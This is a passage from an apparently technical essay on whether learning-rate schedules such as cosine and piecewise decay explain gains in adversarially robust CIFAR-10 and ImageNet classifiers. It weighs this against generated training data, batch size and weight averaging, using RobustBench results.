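The next increase, to 70.7%, coincided with the new schedule, but the number of generated images also rose fiftyfold and training took two and a half times as long. The comparison is closer for a smaller wide ResNet, which both teams trained for 800 epochs with a million generated images and batches of 1,024. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.7% and Wang and colleagues 64.0%, a gap of 3.2 points before rounding.

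Better images explain more than half of that gap. When Wang and colleagues trained on images from an older diffusion model, similar in quality to those Rebuffi and colleagues used, robust accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with their best images. Label smoothing added 0.5 points in their tests and may also have differed between the two recipes. That leaves roughly a point for everything else, including the schedule. This estimate is rough because it adds effects from runs of different lengths, but it makes a large benefit from the schedule unlikely.

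The improvement from 70.7% to 73.7% did not involve a new schedule shape. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% with about the same computation as Wang and colleagues' best run, by training a network with less than a third as many weights on more images. The rest of the gain came from a larger network and more computation.

Extra training images distinguish the top models on RobustBench from the rest more clearly than any schedule does. The 37 highest-ranked models all used extra real or generated images, and the best model without them has 58.1% robust accuracy. In Gowal and colleagues' baseline experiments, adding 500,000 real images raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 58.4% with the same piecewise schedule and a quarter as many weight updates.

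At least seven of the ten highest places belong to Wang and colleagues or to models that build on their recipe, so the top entries should also not be counted as independent evidence for cosine annealing. Researchers have good reason to copy a successful recipe whole, since small changes can reduce robustness, as Pang and colleagues found with weight decay. But copying can also spread a setting that nobody has checked is helpful.

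The closest thing to a controlled comparison on the leaderboard is between Sridhar and colleagues' retrained network and the original, but they changed the size of the learning rate, not the shape of the schedule.

### How generated data changes the problem

When a network trains on CIFAR-10 alone, the schedule has to lower the learning rate far enough to make the network accurate without leaving it much time to overfit. Adding generated images can prevent the overfitting. Wang and colleagues trained the same wide ResNet for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images. Every epoch contained 50,000 images, so the number of updates and the schedule stayed the same. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

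| Generated images | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

With 500,000 or more generated images, robust overfitting disappears and the best epoch is almost the last. This is probably because the network trains on each image fewer times, so it has less opportunity to memorise the attacked images. Each epoch with generated data used 35,000 generated images and 15,000 original ones. Over 400 epochs, the network trained on each generated image about 280 times when there were 50,000 of them, but only 28 times when there were 500,000. It trained on each original image 120 times, compared with 400 times without generated data.

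If training at a low learning rate does no harm, much of the usual difference between schedules should disappear. Piecewise decay's advantage at the best checkpoint and one-cycle's advantage at the final checkpoint both depend on robust overfitting, so neither should matter much. The schedule only has to let the model make good progress and then converge, much as in ordinary training. This would fit Wu and colleagues' report that cosine decay worked best once they added 500,000 images.

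Sudden cuts in the learning rate are safe in this setting too. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a wide ResNet with 500,000 extra real images, and robust accuracy jumped when the rate fell tenfold, with no later decline. Without the extra images, robust accuracy declined soon after the cut, even for the averaged weights. So cosine decay isn't necessary to avoid robust overfitting when there is enough data, and piecewise decay might also work in the leading recipes that use cosine.

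Weight averaging probably narrows the difference between schedules further by removing noise. It helped even in Rebuffi and colleagues' run with extra images, where there was no overfitting to reduce. They suggest that averaging works best when successive networks are about equally robust, and that extra data makes this possible.

### Longer runs and smaller steps

The length of the schedule matters more when there are plenty of training images. Wang and colleagues ran complete schedules of different lengths with 20 million generated images and batches of 2,048. Final robust accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 65.6% after 800 and 66.6% after 1,200, then levelled off at 67.1% after 1,600 and 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

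The two runs without generated images also suggest that a falling learning rate alone does not determine when robust overfitting begins. Robust accuracy peaked at epoch 86 in the 400-epoch run and at epoch 88 in the 800-epoch run. The longer run's schedule was stretched to twice the length, so it reached each learning rate twice as late. If the rate alone controlled the timing, the second peak would have come at around epoch 172.

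Batch size may explain this. If the noise in SGD depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, a rate of 0.2 with batches of 2,048 is equivalent to 0.0125 with the usual batches of 128. That is below the few hundredths at which robust overfitting speeds up in the earlier experiments, so these runs may have been prone to overfitting from the start. But the run without generated images in the table above used batches of 512, for which the equivalent rate is 0.05, and it peaked at nearly the same time. The number of passes through the same images may matter more than the rate.

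Bartoldson and colleagues used a cosine schedule and tuned its peak learning rate and the batch size for different amounts of data. They chose a rate of 0.3 with batches of 1,024 for up to 10 million images, 0.2 with batches of 2,048 for up to 200 million, and 0.1 with batches of 2,048 for 300 million. The ratio of rate to batch size therefore falls by a factor of six from the smallest datasets to the largest. A lower rate may suit the larger datasets because their runs are much longer, which leaves time for many small steps.

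Wang and colleagues' results on batch size are less clear. With five million generated images and a fixed starting rate of 0.2, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 increased robust accuracy from 63.9% to 65.5%. Pang and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10 alone. However, robust accuracy with batches of 512 is 65.2% in this comparison but 64.1% in another experiment in the same paper, with what seem to be the same settings. Some other setting probably differed, and the discrepancy is large enough to make the trend uncertain.

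### The missing comparison

Wang and colleagues varied the batch size, label smoothing, the TRADES parameter, data augmentation and the quality of the generated images, but not the schedule. Bartoldson and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size, but didn't test different schedule shapes. They fitted formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the number and quality of the images, using 233 combinations of network and dataset. These runs all used one type of schedule, so the formulas can't predict the loss under another type.

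The computation required is a good reason not to test schedules on the largest models. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that one update of their adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary update. At the speed Wang and colleagues report, training their best model took about two weeks on eight graphics cards.

They could have run a smaller test. A 400-epoch run of their smaller network takes about a day on four cards, and they trained dozens of such networks for other comparisons. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points across five repeats of one such run, so even one run each with piecewise and cosine decay would probably have revealed a difference of half a point. They would also have needed to tune the peak rate for each schedule.

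### Transformers and ImageNet

Cosine decay is also common in adversarial training of vision transformers, but this may have little to do with robustness. Researchers usually train these networks with a short warm-up and cosine decay even without adversarial training, and Ngnawé and colleagues used the same schedule in all their fine-tuning experiments.

Transformers still trail convolutional networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The best transformer, an XCiT trained with extra data, has 57.6% robust accuracy, while the best wide ResNet trained with extra real images has 66.6%. On ImageNet, the highest score in Bunzel's collection belongs to a large Swin transformer with MeanSparse added, which has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. MeanSparse is applied after training, so its contribution can't be credited to the schedule. An adapted attack lowered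 its CIFAR-10 result, so the ImageNet figure may also be too high.

The generated-data results may not carry over to ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 models in Bunzel's collection used no additional data. Although ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues still saw robust accuracy collapse on ImageNet when they continued training at a low learning rate. Someone training a robust ImageNet model would therefore need to check whether the final checkpoint is the best one, even with a cosine schedule. RobustBench covers only image classifiers, so its rankings are not evidence about schedules for adversarially trained language models.
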